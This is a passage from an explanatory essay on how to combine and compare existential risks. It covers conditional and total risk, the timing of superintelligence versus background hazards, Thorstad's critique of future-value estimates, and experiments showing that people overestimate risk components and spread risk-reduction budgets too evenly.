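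The total risk is an average of the conditional risks, weighted by the probability of each scenario, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest of them, however large their sum. Suppose there are ten mutually exclusive scenarios, each with a 10% chance of coming true, and in each one a different technology has a 20% chance of ending humanity. The ten conditional risks add up to 200%, but the total risk is 20%.

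This again assumes the best case, that nanotechnology poses no risk in the 32 futures where superintelligence went well. If the risk there were 20%, nanotechnology would end about six of those futures, and the total would rise from 58% to 64%.

### State risks, step risks and the price of delay

The order of arrival matters partly because different risks depend on time in different ways. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, which credits the distinction to Bostrom's book, defines a *state risk* as one that comes from being in a certain condition and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. For example, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, so people have a reason to end their exposure early. A *step risk* comes from moving to a new condition, and its size generally does not depend on how long the move takes, so there is no presumption for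 or against delay.

AI is perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. According to the same entry, most existential risk comes from transitions, because human-made risks are much larger than natural ones and tend to be step risks, while natural risks tend to be state risks. This inference seems hasty, because nuclear war is a human-made risk that accumulates for as long as large arsenals exist. Nanotechnology could involve both kinds of risk. Its arrival is a step, but the years between the weapon and the defence are a state. Bostrom's hope that superintelligence would shorten those years depends on treating them as a state.

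Superintelligence that goes well could end many state risks, so delaying it leaves humanity exposed to them for longer. Suppose that superintelligence built today has a 20% chance of ending humanity and would otherwise remove every other risk. Suppose also that, until it is built, all the other dangers together have a hazard rate of 0.1% a year. (Over a century this comes to 9.5%, close to the 9% total of Ord's figures for everything except AI.) A ten-year delay then exposes humanity to about 1% of background risk. The delay is worthwhile if it cuts the AI risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points, from 20% to below 19.2%. The required cut is less than a full point because in a fifth of the futures that the background dangers end, AI would have ended humanity anyway.

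In symbols, let $h$ be the background hazard rate, $t$ the length of the delay, and $p$ and $p'$ the AI risk before and after it. The delay lowers the total risk if

$$e^{-ht}(1-p') > 1-p.$$

The left side is the chance of surviving both the wait and the arrival of superintelligence, and the right side is the chance of surviving if it arrives at once. The cut in AI risk that makes a ten-year delay worthwhile varies a great deal with the background hazard:

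| Background hazard per year | Cut needed if the AI risk is 20% | Cut needed if the AI risk is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |
| 0.5% | 4.1 points | 2.1 points |
| 1% | 8.4 points | 4.2 points |

The loss from waiting is smaller when the AI risk is high, because fewer of the futures lost during the wait would have gone well. It is also smaller if superintelligence would remove only some of the other risks. If it removed half the background hazard, each figure in the table would fall by about half.

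By the same reasoning, the best delay lasts as long as the chance that superintelligence goes well grows by a larger percentage each year than the background hazard, and ends when the two are equal. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) attributes this rule to a 2021 model by Binder. With a hazard of 0.1% a year and an 80% chance of success, waiting another year is worthwhile if it adds more than 0.08 percentage points to that chance. Suppose safety research reduces the remaining AI risk by 10% a year, starting from 20%. The best delay is then about 30 years. By then the AI risk is about 1%, and the total risk, including the background risk during the wait, is about 4%. If research reduces the AI risk by only 1% a year, the best delay is about 79 years and the total risk is still 16%.

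Never building superintelligence avoids the AI risk, but the background risk keeps accumulating. At 0.1% a year, it reaches 20% after 223 years. Beyond that point, in this model, humanity would have been safer taking the 20% risk at the start. This result depends on the annual risk staying constant for centuries. If people found other ways to reduce it quickly enough, the accumulated risk might never reach 20%.

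Much therefore depends on the background hazard, which nobody can measure. In his 2014 book, Bostrom judged the risks of remaining in the present condition to be low compared with the step risk from AI, which is a large part of why he thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably undesirable. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the book, reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei based on the great filter, whatever stops life from spreading visibly through space. A hostile AI is probably not the filter, because it would spread visibly itself. If superintelligence also makes a civilisation fairly safe, the filter may be a danger that comes before AI. The background hazard, and so the risk of delaying AI, would then be higher than it looks.

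The objection is only as strong as the case for a filter in humanity's future, and the filter could lie in the past, for example if life hardly ever begins. One participant in the reading group replied that the known risks do not look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, and took this as evidence that humanity has already passed the filter. Amodei's argument implies that the danger may be one nobody has thought of, which makes it difficult to assign a hazard rate.

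### AI that raises other risks first

The background hazard may not stay at 0.1% while humanity waits. Bostrom (2026) suggests that AI systems close to AGI could make the world more dangerous, for instance by helping more people produce new and deadlier biological weapons or by raising the stakes of competition between governments until a major war breaks out. These systems would arrive before superintelligence and would lack the power to prevent the disasters they made possible.

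Suppose that superintelligence is ten years away and has a 20% chance of ending humanity. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year, background dangers end humanity first in 1.0% of futures, superintelligence ends it in 19.8%, and the total is 20.8%. If weaker AI raises the background hazard to 0.5% a year, these figures become 4.9%, 19.0% and 23.9%.

In this case, separate estimates can add up to less than the total. A biologist who assumed that AI would have no effect on biology or war might put the background risk at 1%, and an AI researcher might put the risk from superintelligence at 20%. Their sum of 21% is almost three points too low, because the interaction between the two dangers has a larger effect than preemption.

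The effect of a pause also depends on what weaker AI can already do when the pause begins. If people stopped development just after AI had raised the hazard to 0.5% a year, waiting another ten years would have to cut the AI risk by 4.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, instead of 0.8. If they slowed down earlier, before such systems existed, the hazard would stay near 0.1% a year for longer.

Bostrom expects any sudden change in death rates around this time to be an increase, which he treats as a reason for a shorter pause once AI reaches that level. Weaker AI could lower existential risk if it mainly helped people detect pathogens and develop vaccines. A background hazard of 0.05% a year would halve the risk added by waiting ten years, to about 0.4 percentage points.

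### The dispute over timing

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan includes an agreement between the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Several companies in different countries would scale up slowly instead of racing in secret. They would be open about nearly everything except their models' internal parameters, so that outsiders could check their work. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, said that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The group does not think people can prevent superintelligence, but it wants more time to deal with loss of control, mass unemployment and the concentration of power in a few companies and countries.

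On the figures used above, even if superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2026, waiting until 2040 at a background hazard of 0.1% a year is worthwhile if it cuts a 20% AI risk by more than about 1.1 percentage points. At a hazard of 1% a year, it would have to cut the risk by 12 points. The case for the plan is therefore strong for anyone who thinks the background risk is small and fourteen years of preparation would make a real difference.

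Bostrom's 2026 paper reaches a very different answer, mainly because he considers only the interests of people who are alive now. For them, ageing and disease are part of the background danger. Bostrom puts their average remaining life expectancy at 40 years. He assumes that successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

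A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a hazard of 2.5% a year, 25 times the existential hazard of 0.1%. With an AI risk of 20%, launching at once gives an average of 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120 years of life. Waiting ten years gives about 1,099 years even if the delay removes the AI risk entirely, because more than a fifth of people die during the wait. Someone who wants to maximise average years of life would therefore reject a ten-year delay however much it improved safety. Someone who wants only to minimise existential risk could agree on every probability and still accept the delay if it reduced the AI risk by 0.8 percentage points.

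Bostrom does not argue in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that speed lowers the total existential risk. He had planned to analyse which timing minimises this risk, but according to a note at the top of the online version, he left that for future work "which might never get done". He also cites his own 2003 paper, which shows that even very long delays can in theory be best for future generations if they lower existential risk.

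Some of his other assumptions favour waiting longer. If people care less about years in the distant future, or if each additional year of life is worth less to them than the one before, the best launch date moves later. An effective treatment for ageing would also push it back, possibly by decades, because people would then lose less by waiting. Giving priority to the worst off moves it earlier, since the old and the sick have less time to wait.

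Bostrom's most distinctive proposal is to move quickly towards AGI and then pause before deploying it fully, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Until AGI exists, safety researchers must work on weaker systems and guess which methods will still apply. Once it exists, they can study it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects safety research to progress very rapidly for weeks or months, then fast for about another year, and then with diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best pause after reaching AGI lasts a few months or a few years. Its length should also depend on safety tests, with developers launching the system sooner if it keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing.

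If most safety progress becomes possible only once AGI exists, ten years of delay before AGI would reduce existential risk less than one year of delay after it. The AI Futures Project's plan could also provide time when safety work is more productive, because companies would spend years working with gradually more capable systems. But Bostrom's plan requires developers to stop just when continuing has the most commercial and military value. He notes that the value of testing depends on whether developers are willing to act on the results.

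In his 2014 book, Bostrom set out an argument for starting work on superintelligence early. It holds that society will prepare seriously only after a large research effort has begun. An effort that begins while the supporting technology is still primitive will take longer to succeed, which leaves more time to prepare. Now that such an effort exists, the argument no longer supports going faster, because speeding up would shorten the time for preparation.

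The calculations so far assume that a delay has no harmful effects apart from the background risk. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Developers might move their work to less scrupulous countries or into secret military projects. Hardware and algorithms might continue to improve during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. Governments might also build a system of control to enforce the pause and push the world towards totalitarianism. If a ten-year pause carried a 2% chance of creating a permanent dictatorship, it would have to cut a 20% AI risk by about 2.5 percentage points to break even, three times as much as before. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the 2040 plan, knows that governments may ignore it, but he told Axios that it was still good to recommend "what would actually be good".

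## What it is worth to reduce one risk while others remain

Anyone choosing which danger to work on needs to know how much reducing it would lower the total risk. A danger's share of the total is a poor guide to this. In Turchin's example of two successive 90% risks, the biological catastrophe accounts for 90 of the 99 percentage points of total risk and AI for 9, yet removing either one lowers the total from 99% to 90%.

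If the two dangers are independent, then in 81 of the hundred futures both would strike given the chance. In nine only the biological danger would, in another nine only AI would, and in one neither would. A perfect vaccine saves the nine futures in which the biological danger was the only threat. In the 81 futures with both dangers, it only delays catastrophe until AI arrives. Making AI safe also saves just nine futures, because the biological catastrophe comes first in those 81. Removing both dangers saves 99 futures, while the separate gains add up to only 18.

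When dangers come one after another, removing one raises the chance of survival by its unconditional risk times the chance of surviving everything after it. For the biological catastrophe, that is 90% × 10%, or 9 percentage points. Nothing comes after AI in the example, so its unconditional risk and the gain from removing it are both 9 points. For every earlier danger, the unconditional risk is larger than the gain.

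If the dangers overlap in time, each danger's share of the total risk exaggerates the gain from removing it. In the earlier example with hazard rates of 2% a year for a pandemic and 1% a year for a nuclear war, pandemics account for 63.3 percentage points of a total risk of 95.0% over a century. But removing pandemics would still leave a 63.2% risk from war, so the total would fall by only 31.8 points. Removing the risk of war would lower the total by 8.6 points, although war accounts for 31.7. Pandemics are therefore twice as important as war when measured by share, and almost four times as important when measured by gain. In the EA Forum entry that compares risks by their contribution to the total, "contribution" could mean either measure.

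### The value of one percentage point

Let $s_i$ be the chance of surviving danger $i$. If the dangers are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is $S=s_1s_2\cdots s_n$. Cutting the risk from danger $i$ by an amount $x$ raises $s_i$ by $x$ and leaves the other factors alone, so survival rises by

$$\Delta S = x\prod_{j\ne i}s_j = x\,\frac{S}{s_i}.$$

A one-point cut in one risk thus raises overall survival by one point times the chance of surviving all the others.

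If two independent risks are 90% and 10%, the total risk is 91%. Cutting the larger risk by one percentage point raises the chance of survival by 0.9 points, because 90% of futures survive the smaller one, while the same cut to the smaller risk raises it by only 0.1 points. Removing the larger risk altogether lowers the total by 81 points, to 10%, while removing the smaller one lowers it by 1 point, to 90%. The first gain is 81 times the second because the larger risk has nine times as many points to remove, and removing each one adds nine times as much to the chance of survival. If the smaller danger came first, it would account for 10 points of the total, but removing it would still raise the chance of survival by only 1 point.

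The formula also gives a quick way to compare removals. Removing danger $i$ means cutting its risk $r_i$ to zero, which gains

$$r_i\,\frac{S}{s_i}=S\,\frac{r_i}{1-r_i}.$$

The last fraction is the odds of the catastrophe. Since $S$ is the same for every risk, the gain from removing a risk is proportional to its odds. A 90% risk has odds of 9 to 1 and a 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9, which is why removing the 90% risk gains 81 times as much.

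The philosopher Adam Elga, who studied such choices with Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths, gives a more surprising example, in which humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, even though the second improvement is eight times as large in percentage points. The first improvement raises the chance of surviving both catastrophes from 1.6% to 3.6%, while the second raises it only to 3.2%. The value of a measure depends on the factor by which it multiplies the chance of survival, which is 2.25 for the first improvement and 2 for the second.

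These calculations leave out the cost of reducing a risk by a percentage point. Taking a point off the 90% risk is worth nine times as much as taking one off the 10% risk, so if it costs twenty times as much, the money is better spent on the smaller risk. Finding the best way to divide a whole budget is harder, and participants in the experiment by Elga and his colleagues spread their money too evenly.

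### Why the gain grows as other risks disappear

Removing one existential risk raises the value of removing the next. With three independent risks of 50% each, the total risk is 87.5%. Removing one lowers the total to 75%, which raises the chance of survival by 12.5 percentage points. Removing the second adds 25 points, and removing the third adds 50. The three risks are the same size, and removing each one doubles the chance of survival, but doubling a larger chance adds more points.

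The value of work on one danger therefore depends on what happens to the others. With a 90% risk from AI and another from biology, making AI safe raises the chance of survival by 9 percentage points if the biological danger remains and by 90 if someone else has removed it. If there is an even chance that someone will, the average gain is 49.5 points. A funder who assumes that everyone else will fail would see little value in AI safety, while one who expects the biologists to succeed would see a great deal, even if both agreed about the risk from AI.

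Elga notes that Ord had already discussed how the value of reducing a risk depends on its starting level, in Appendix D of *The Precipice* (2020). He adds that, according to Ord, this dependence matters little when all the risks are very close to zero.

These gains also depend on independence. With net risks of 10% and 20%, the same two dangers that illustrated Ord's check for correlation, the gains are:

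| Relation between the dangers | Total risk | Gain from removing the 10% risk | Gain from removing the 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully anticorrelated | 30% | 10 points | 20 points |
| Independent | 28% | 8 points | 18 points |
| Fully correlated | 20% | 0 points | 10 points |

In the last row, the larger danger would end every future that the smaller one would, so removing only the smaller one saves nobody. If most risks are positively correlated, as Ord expects, working on a single danger gains less than the formula for independent risks implies. Working on a common cause can gain more, because it lowers several risks in the same futures.

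### When the risks are small

Vasco Grilo replied to Elga on the EA Forum that the effect depends on implausibly high risks. An example in Elga's post combined risks of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leave a 0.0774% chance of survival. Grilo thinks humanity's chance of surviving the near term is close to 100%. In that case, he argued, one can add up the reductions in the separate risks. Leaving aside diminishing returns, all the money should then go to whichever risk falls by the most percentage points per dollar.

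Elga agreed that the effect makes very little difference when all the risks are close to zero. Grilo answered that they need not be so small, and that 10% is low enough. If people cut two risks $r_1$ and $r_2$ by $d_1$ and $d_2$, survival rises by

$$(1-r_2)\,d_1+(1-r_1)\,d_2+d_1d_2.$$

When neither risk is above 10%, both brackets are at least 0.9, and the last term is negligible for small cuts. Cutting each of two 10% risks by one percentage point raises the chance of survival by 1.81 percentage points, compared with 2 if the cuts are simply added.

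Elga calculated in reply that if humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small cut in the larger risk is worth 10% more than an equal cut in the smaller. With survival chances of 80% and 99%, it is worth about 24% more. He concluded that a risk's starting level matters, but only modestly when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90%.

Ord's estimates support Grilo on this point. If the risk is 10% from AI and 3.3% from engineered pandemics, reducing AI risk by one percentage point is worth about 7% more than reducing pandemic risk by the same amount. The uncertainty about the cost of each reduction is surely larger than that. But for someone who puts AI risk at 60% and accepts Ord's figure for pandemics, the AI reduction is worth 2.4 times as much as the pandemic one. Whether simple addition is good enough therefore depends on estimates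 that people dispute.

A method can also rank risks correctly but overstate the value of reducing them. Suppose there are ten independent risks of 10% each. Cutting any of them by one percentage point is equally valuable, so Grilo's method ranks them correctly. But the chance of surviving the other nine is only 39%, so the cut raises the chance of surviving all ten by 0.39 points, and simple addition overstates the gain by a factor of 2.6. The error matters when deciding whether to spend money on existential risk or on malaria, though not when choosing among the ten risks.

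### Risks in later centuries

The list of other risks is much longer if it includes those of all future centuries. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that researchers have greatly overestimated the value of preventing catastrophes, partly by leaving out these later risks. He treats all existential catastrophes as extinctions to keep the models simple.

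Thorstad criticises a claim that Bostrom made in 2013. If a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, about $10^{16}$ lives lie ahead. Bostrom inferred that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or $10^{-8}$, is worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad accepts the multiplication but calls the claim misleading, because the reduction has to apply to the *cumulative* risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any point in the billion years. People today mostly influence the *period* risk, the chance in a single period such as the present century. Survival chances multiply from one century to the next, so at a constant 20% risk per century humanity has an 11% chance of lasting a thousand years. To reduce the cumulative risk by $10^{-8}$, humanity would need at least that chance of surviving all ten million centuries, which requires a risk of at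 most about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million). That is roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the 15% to 20% that many of the people he criticises give for this century.

It does so only if the risk is the same in every century, as Dan Keys pointed out in a comment on Eevee and Thorstad (2023), *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Keys imagines someone who thinks humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of lasting a billion. Raising the first figure from 1% to 1.01% is enough to raise the chance of lasting a billion years by $10^{-8}$. Thorstad replied that he had chosen the simpler calculation to show why the two kinds of risk need separate treatment. He agreed that an average rate can mislead if the risk varies a lot between centuries.

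His argument about background risk also assumes a constant rate. If the overall risk is $r$ in every century, humanity can expect to survive $(1-r)/r$ more centuries, which is four centuries at 20% and 99 at 1%. At 20%, Bostrom's estimate of $10^{16}$ future lives falls to about four billion. Cutting this century's risk by $x$, without changing the risk in later centuries, adds $x/r$ centuries on average. A one-point cut at 20% therefore adds five years. Removing all of this century's risk adds exactly one century, however large the risk was, because the risk in later centuries stays the same.

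Thorstad applies this to a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of what the world would gain by spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1% of its current level. They assumed a population of ten billion for a million years. In one of their three models, the chance of a biological extinction is between 5 and 14 in 100,000 per century, and the programme costs $18 to $50 for each year of life it saves. Thorstad's corrections change that as follows:

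| Effect of the programme | Overall risk of 1% a century | Overall risk of 20% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts biological risk by 1% in every century | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| Cuts biological risk by 1% in this century only | $1,800 to $5,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

Thorstad compares these costs with those of the best global health charities, about $100 per year of life. Only the top left figures meet that standard. But many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life, so most of the other figures could still justify public spending.

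The top left figures allow for a background risk but happen to equal the original ones, which shows that the correction need not be large. Most of the fall comes from assuming a 20% risk for ten thousand centuries, or from limiting the programme's effect to one of them. None of it comes from other catastrophes in the same century, since Thorstad assumes for simplicity that a biological and a non-biological catastrophe never happen in the same century. Someone who cares only about surviving this century can ignore almost all of the correction. If the total risk for the century is 20%, the chance of surviving the other dangers is at least 80%, so cutting any single independent risk by one percentage point still raises the chance of surviving the century by at least 0.8 points.

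Thorstad argues that if high risks persist, there is less future to save, which matters to people who care about the distant future. Those who want more work on existential risk tend to argue that the risks are high, and their critics argue that they are low, so each side may have been supporting the other's conclusion. The effect is clearest for a cut of a fixed number of percentage points, which is worth less when the persistent risk is higher. In the model above, however, halving the risk for one century adds half a century whether that risk is 20% or 1%.

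How low the later risk must be depends on how much larger the future could become. Thorstad discusses a model by Christian Tarsney in which humanity begins to settle the stars after a thousand years, spreading at a tenth of the speed of light. In this model, spending a million dollars on surviving the first thousand years does more good than spending it on health today if the later extinction risk is below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad thinks each new colony would take about a thousand years to mature before it sent out settlers, which lowers the threshold to about 0.15%.

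### Will the danger pass?

Ord does not expect existential risk to stay at its present level. He argues that because humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, it will face a test over the next few centuries, and that it must become a society that never again poses such risks to itself. If it passes, its future could be very long. Thorstad calls this view the Time of Perils hypothesis and regards it as the only clearly viable way for someone who thinks the risks are high to argue that reducing them has astronomical value.

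Joe Benton made the same reply in the discussion of the post by Eevee and Thorstad, using a model of ten dangerous centuries followed by a much safer period. With invented numbers, if the risk is 10% a century for ten centuries and 0.01% a century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds about 39 centuries to humanity's expected future. If the risk stays at 10% forever, the same cut adds ten years. In the first case, humanity has only a 39% chance of surviving the nine remaining dangerous centuries, but this reduces the value of the cut by a factor of less than three.

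The hypothesis can dominate the calculation even if it is unlikely. If there is a 5% chance that the risk falls in this way and a 95% chance that it stays at 10%, the one-point cut adds about two centuries on average, twenty times as much as under a constant risk. Benton finds it hard to justify giving the hypothesis a negligible probability, because humanity might settle other planets, AI might help to lock in a stable and safe society, and the far future is so difficult to predict.

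Thorstad doubts that such a fall in risk is coming. On the standard account, technology creates the danger, and technology is improving rapidly, so he asks why the risk should drop. He also objects to settling the matter by giving the hypothesis of a fall some modest probability, since "assignments of probability are not arguments". The demand for reasons is fair, but it also applies to the assumption that risk stays constant. A rate of 20% for ten thousand centuries is also a strong forecast. To reject the case for prevention on these grounds, one would need to be very confident that the risk will never fall far, and doubt about any particular route to safety doesn't justify that confidence.

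Another reply is that some efforts lower many risks at once, as a stronger international body or a more cautious scientific culture might. Within a century this helps a good deal. With three independent risks of 50% each, cutting one to 40% lowers the total risk by 2.5 percentage points, while cutting all three to 40% lowers it by 9.1, more than three times as much.

But Thorstad's argument covers reductions in all risks together, because later centuries bring new dangers. If the overall risk is 20% per century, halving it for this century alone adds half a century to the expected future. Halving it permanently adds five centuries, raising the expected future from four centuries to nine. Whether an effort lasts therefore matters most. Thorstad describes this as a problem of coordination between generations, in which each has to make sacrifices mainly for the benefit of later ones and cannot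 punish those that refuse. If the aim is an average risk of one in a million per century and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk at all to make up for it. This is a serious obstacle to permanent safety, but less of one if a single change, such as settling many planets, would lower the risk without requiring sacrifices from every generation.

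### Extinction risk and impatience

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that a growing belief in extinction could discourage people from preventing it. In its model, a person has a constant chance $m$ of dying in each period, and humanity has a constant chance $M$ of going extinct. A purely selfish person discounts the future for both risks, because either event would end their life. Someone who cares about their descendants discounts it less for individual deaths, since children replace those who die, but no descendants would survive extinction. For a family of constant size, the discount rate is therefore exactly $M$. At an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, a benefit fifty years away counts for 95% of its value, and at 1% it counts for 61%.

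Prevention costs money now and its benefits come later, so Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat gives people less incentive to invest in avoiding it. For example, if a family's size and wellbeing stay constant, permanently cutting its extinction risk by a tenth is worth 111 years of present wellbeing when the risk is 0.1% a year, but only 11 years when it is 1%. The mechanism is much the same as Thorstad's, since a higher risk leaves less of a future to protect.

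This result, however, depends on the model leaving out every reason for impatience other than extinction risk. Growiec and Prettner note that macroeconomic models typically discount the future by around 5% a year. Adding a discount rate of even 2% to the extinction risk reverses the comparison, making the same cut worth about 0.2 years at the lower risk and 1.1 years at the higher one. At that rate, the incentive to make a small proportional cut grows with the extinction risk until the risk reaches 2% a year, then shrinks.

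## Experiments on judging and reducing several risks at once

The calculations so far take the probabilities as given and assume that whoever acts on them can do the arithmetic. In psychology experiments, however, people who estimate the parts of a category one at a time tend to give figures whose total is too high, and people who divide money among several risks tend to spread it too evenly.

### Parts that add up to more than the whole

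People think it more likely that someone died of "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than of "natural causes", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a theory on results like this in *Support Theory* (1994). They call listing what a category contains *unpacking*. Unpacking an outcome raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternatives lowers it. When people judge the probabilities of three or more parts separately, the total tends to exceed their estimate for the whole, a pattern known as *subadditivity*.

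Tversky and Koehler tested whether participants were simply taking a hint from the question, for example by assuming that heart disease is common because a researcher mentions it. They told people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples who have that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%, even though people had no reason to treat a digit from their own telephone number as a hint.

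In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support $s$, roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it, and the judged probability of $A$ rather than $B$ is

$$P(A,B)=\frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}.$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an existential catastrophe has happened and one of three equally plausible dangers caused it. Each danger has a support of 10 when someone thinks about it alone. The other two should have a combined support of 20, but they have only 15 because grouping them as "something else" brings less to mind. The person therefore gives each danger a probability of 10/(10 + 15), or 40%, and the three probabilities add up to 120%. With only two dangers, neither is grouped with another, so both judgments use the same two amounts of support and the probabilities add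 up to 100%, as Tversky and Koehler found.

The effect also appears in medical diagnosis. *Medicine in words and numbers* gave participants three case descriptions, each with a list of diagnoses, exactly one of which had to be right. The short list had two named diagnoses and "other", and the long list split "other" into several diagnoses. Participants' probabilities added up to more than 100% for all three cases with both lists, whether they answered in words, in numbers or on a scale that combined them. The excess was larger with the long list.

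*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* offers a different explanation. In its model, people imagine a few cases, count how many contain the event, and then adjust the result towards 50% because they have so few cases. If they imagine eight cases and adjust moderately, their average estimate is 80% of the true probability plus ten percentage points. Two equally likely alternatives then get 50% each, which is correct. Four get 30% each, which adds up to 120%, and ten get 18% each, which adds up to 180%. In experiments, as in the model, the excess over 100% grows with the number of parts and is zero on average when there are only two alternatives and one of them must be true.

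### Telling the error from a legitimate sum

The ten alternatives in the sampling model are shares of the same cases, so they cannot total more than 100%, and their sum of 180% must be a mistake. Turchin's two 90% figures also add up to 180%, but that sum is valid because each figure is conditional on something different.

One can find out which kind of sum a forecaster has given by asking, "Out of a hundred futures that start today, in how many is this danger the first to cause an existential catastrophe?" The forecaster answers this for every danger and also says in how many futures no catastrophe happens. Someone who holds Turchin's view would answer 90 for biology, 9 for AI and 1 for survival. Someone who has inflated the separate risks would give answers that still add up to more than a hundred.

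A forecaster can also understand that the first danger can preempt the second and still overstate the second. Suppose two dangers come in a fixed order and each was given a 60% risk. If these are conditional risks, the answers should be 60% for the first danger, 24% for the second and 16% for neither. A forecaster who answers 60%, 35% and 16% has lowered the second figure, but not by enough.

Forecasters have to be asked about each danger separately, because asking them to divide a hundred futures among the dangers would force the answers to add up to a hundred and hide the error. Asking about futures could also hide some of the error, because Tversky and Koehler found less subadditivity when people judged frequencies than when they judged probabilities. A sum of exactly a hundred would therefore show that the forecaster understands the question, but the original percentages might still have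 been too high.

Another check is to split a category. One group of forecasters could estimate the unconditional risk from engineered pandemics, while a similar group estimates it separately for viruses, bacteria and everything else. Preemption wouldn't make the second group's sum higher, since the question already counts only the first catastrophe. If that sum is higher on average, the wording probably raised it.

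Published estimates give mixed evidence of subadditivity. The Metaculus answers that added up to 105% are a plausible example. In the Oxford survey and the superforecasters' estimates, the separate risks added up to less than the total. Incomplete lists of risks and the use of medians could have hidden some subadditivity in those two cases, but it must have been too small to outweigh their effects.

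The bias can also go the other way when people read probabilities instead of producing them. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* reports a replication of an experiment in which an outcome seemed less likely to people who saw its probability split into several parts than to people who saw a single figure. The effect was strong among participants who didn't mention the total probability when they explained their answers, and absent among those who did. Of the people who saw several figures, 61% mentioned the total, compared with 84% of those who saw one. A reader of a table like Ord's might similarly underestimate the overall danger if the table had no row for the total.

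### Dividing $100 million among three disasters

In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked participants to imagine running an organisation dedicated to reducing existential risk, with $100 million to divide among three independent disasters. Participants saw the chance of each disaster and how far that chance would fall if the whole budget went to it. Half the budget would achieve half the reduction. The goal was to minimise the chance that any of the three disasters happened, which is the same as maximising the product of the three survival chances.

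The best division follows from a short calculation. Let $s_i$ be the chance of surviving disaster $i$ if nobody spends anything, $a_i$ the amount by which the whole budget would raise that chance, and $v_i$ the share of the budget that disaster $i$ receives. The chance of surviving everything is

$$\prod_i (s_i+a_iv_i)=\prod_i a_i\;\times\;\prod_i\left(\frac{s_i}{a_i}+v_i\right).$$

The first product on the right is fixed, so only the second matters. Elga and colleagues call the ratio $c_i=s_i/a_i$ the *complacency* of a risk, because a high value means that the risk is either easy to survive or hard to reduce. Every share of the budget adds directly to the complacency of the risk that receives it. The shares always add up to one, and a product of numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are as equal as possible. The money should therefore go to the risk with the lowest complacency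 until it draws level with the next lowest, then to both, and so on until the budget runs out. If $k$ risks end up with money and $\bar c$ is their average complacency at the start, each of them gets

$$v_i=\frac1k+(\bar c-c_i).$$

The ratio also explains why, in the earlier example, raising one survival chance from 4% to 9% beat raising another from 40% to 80%. If each improvement would use the whole budget, complacency is 4/5, or 0.8, for the first risk and 40/40, or 1, for the second, so the first has priority.

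In an invented task with three disasters, the chance of surviving disaster A is 10%, and spending the whole budget on it would raise that to 30%. For B the figures are 40% and 80%, and for C they are 70% and 90%. The complacencies are 0.5, 1 and 3.5. The first $50 million should go to A, which raises its complacency to B's. A and B should then share the rest equally, and C should get nothing.

| Division of the budget | A | B | C | Chance of surviving all three |
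|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | $0 | $0 | $0 | 2.8% |
| Everything on B, where money buys the most points | $0 | $100m | $0 | 5.6% |
| Equal shares | $33m | $33m | $33m | 6.8% |
| Everything on A | $100m | $0 | $0 | 8.4% |
| Best division | $75m | $25m | $0 | 8.8% |

Spending the budget on A would raise the overall chance of survival twice as much as spending it on B, even though it would take only 20 points off A's risk, compared with 40 off B's. Each point taken off A's risk is worth four times as much as a point off B's, because a cut is worth more when the other risks are easier to survive.

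### What people did with the money

In November 2023, Elga and colleagues recruited 1,199 people in the United States for their first experiment. They analysed the answers of the 783 who finished and passed an attention check. Each person did six of 120 tasks. The researchers chose the 120 tasks so that the best division ranged from putting everything into one project to giving all three equal shares.

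They used *entropy* to measure how evenly people spread the money. Entropy is zero when one project gets everything and about 1.10 when three projects get equal amounts. The best divisions had an average entropy of 0.83. The participants' divisions averaged 1.03, which is close to an even split.

Participants did give more to the disasters that money could reduce most. They responded much less to the baseline chance of survival. To measure this, Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule to the answers, in which each disaster gets a score

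$$w_i=-\beta_s\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}+\beta_a\frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j},$$

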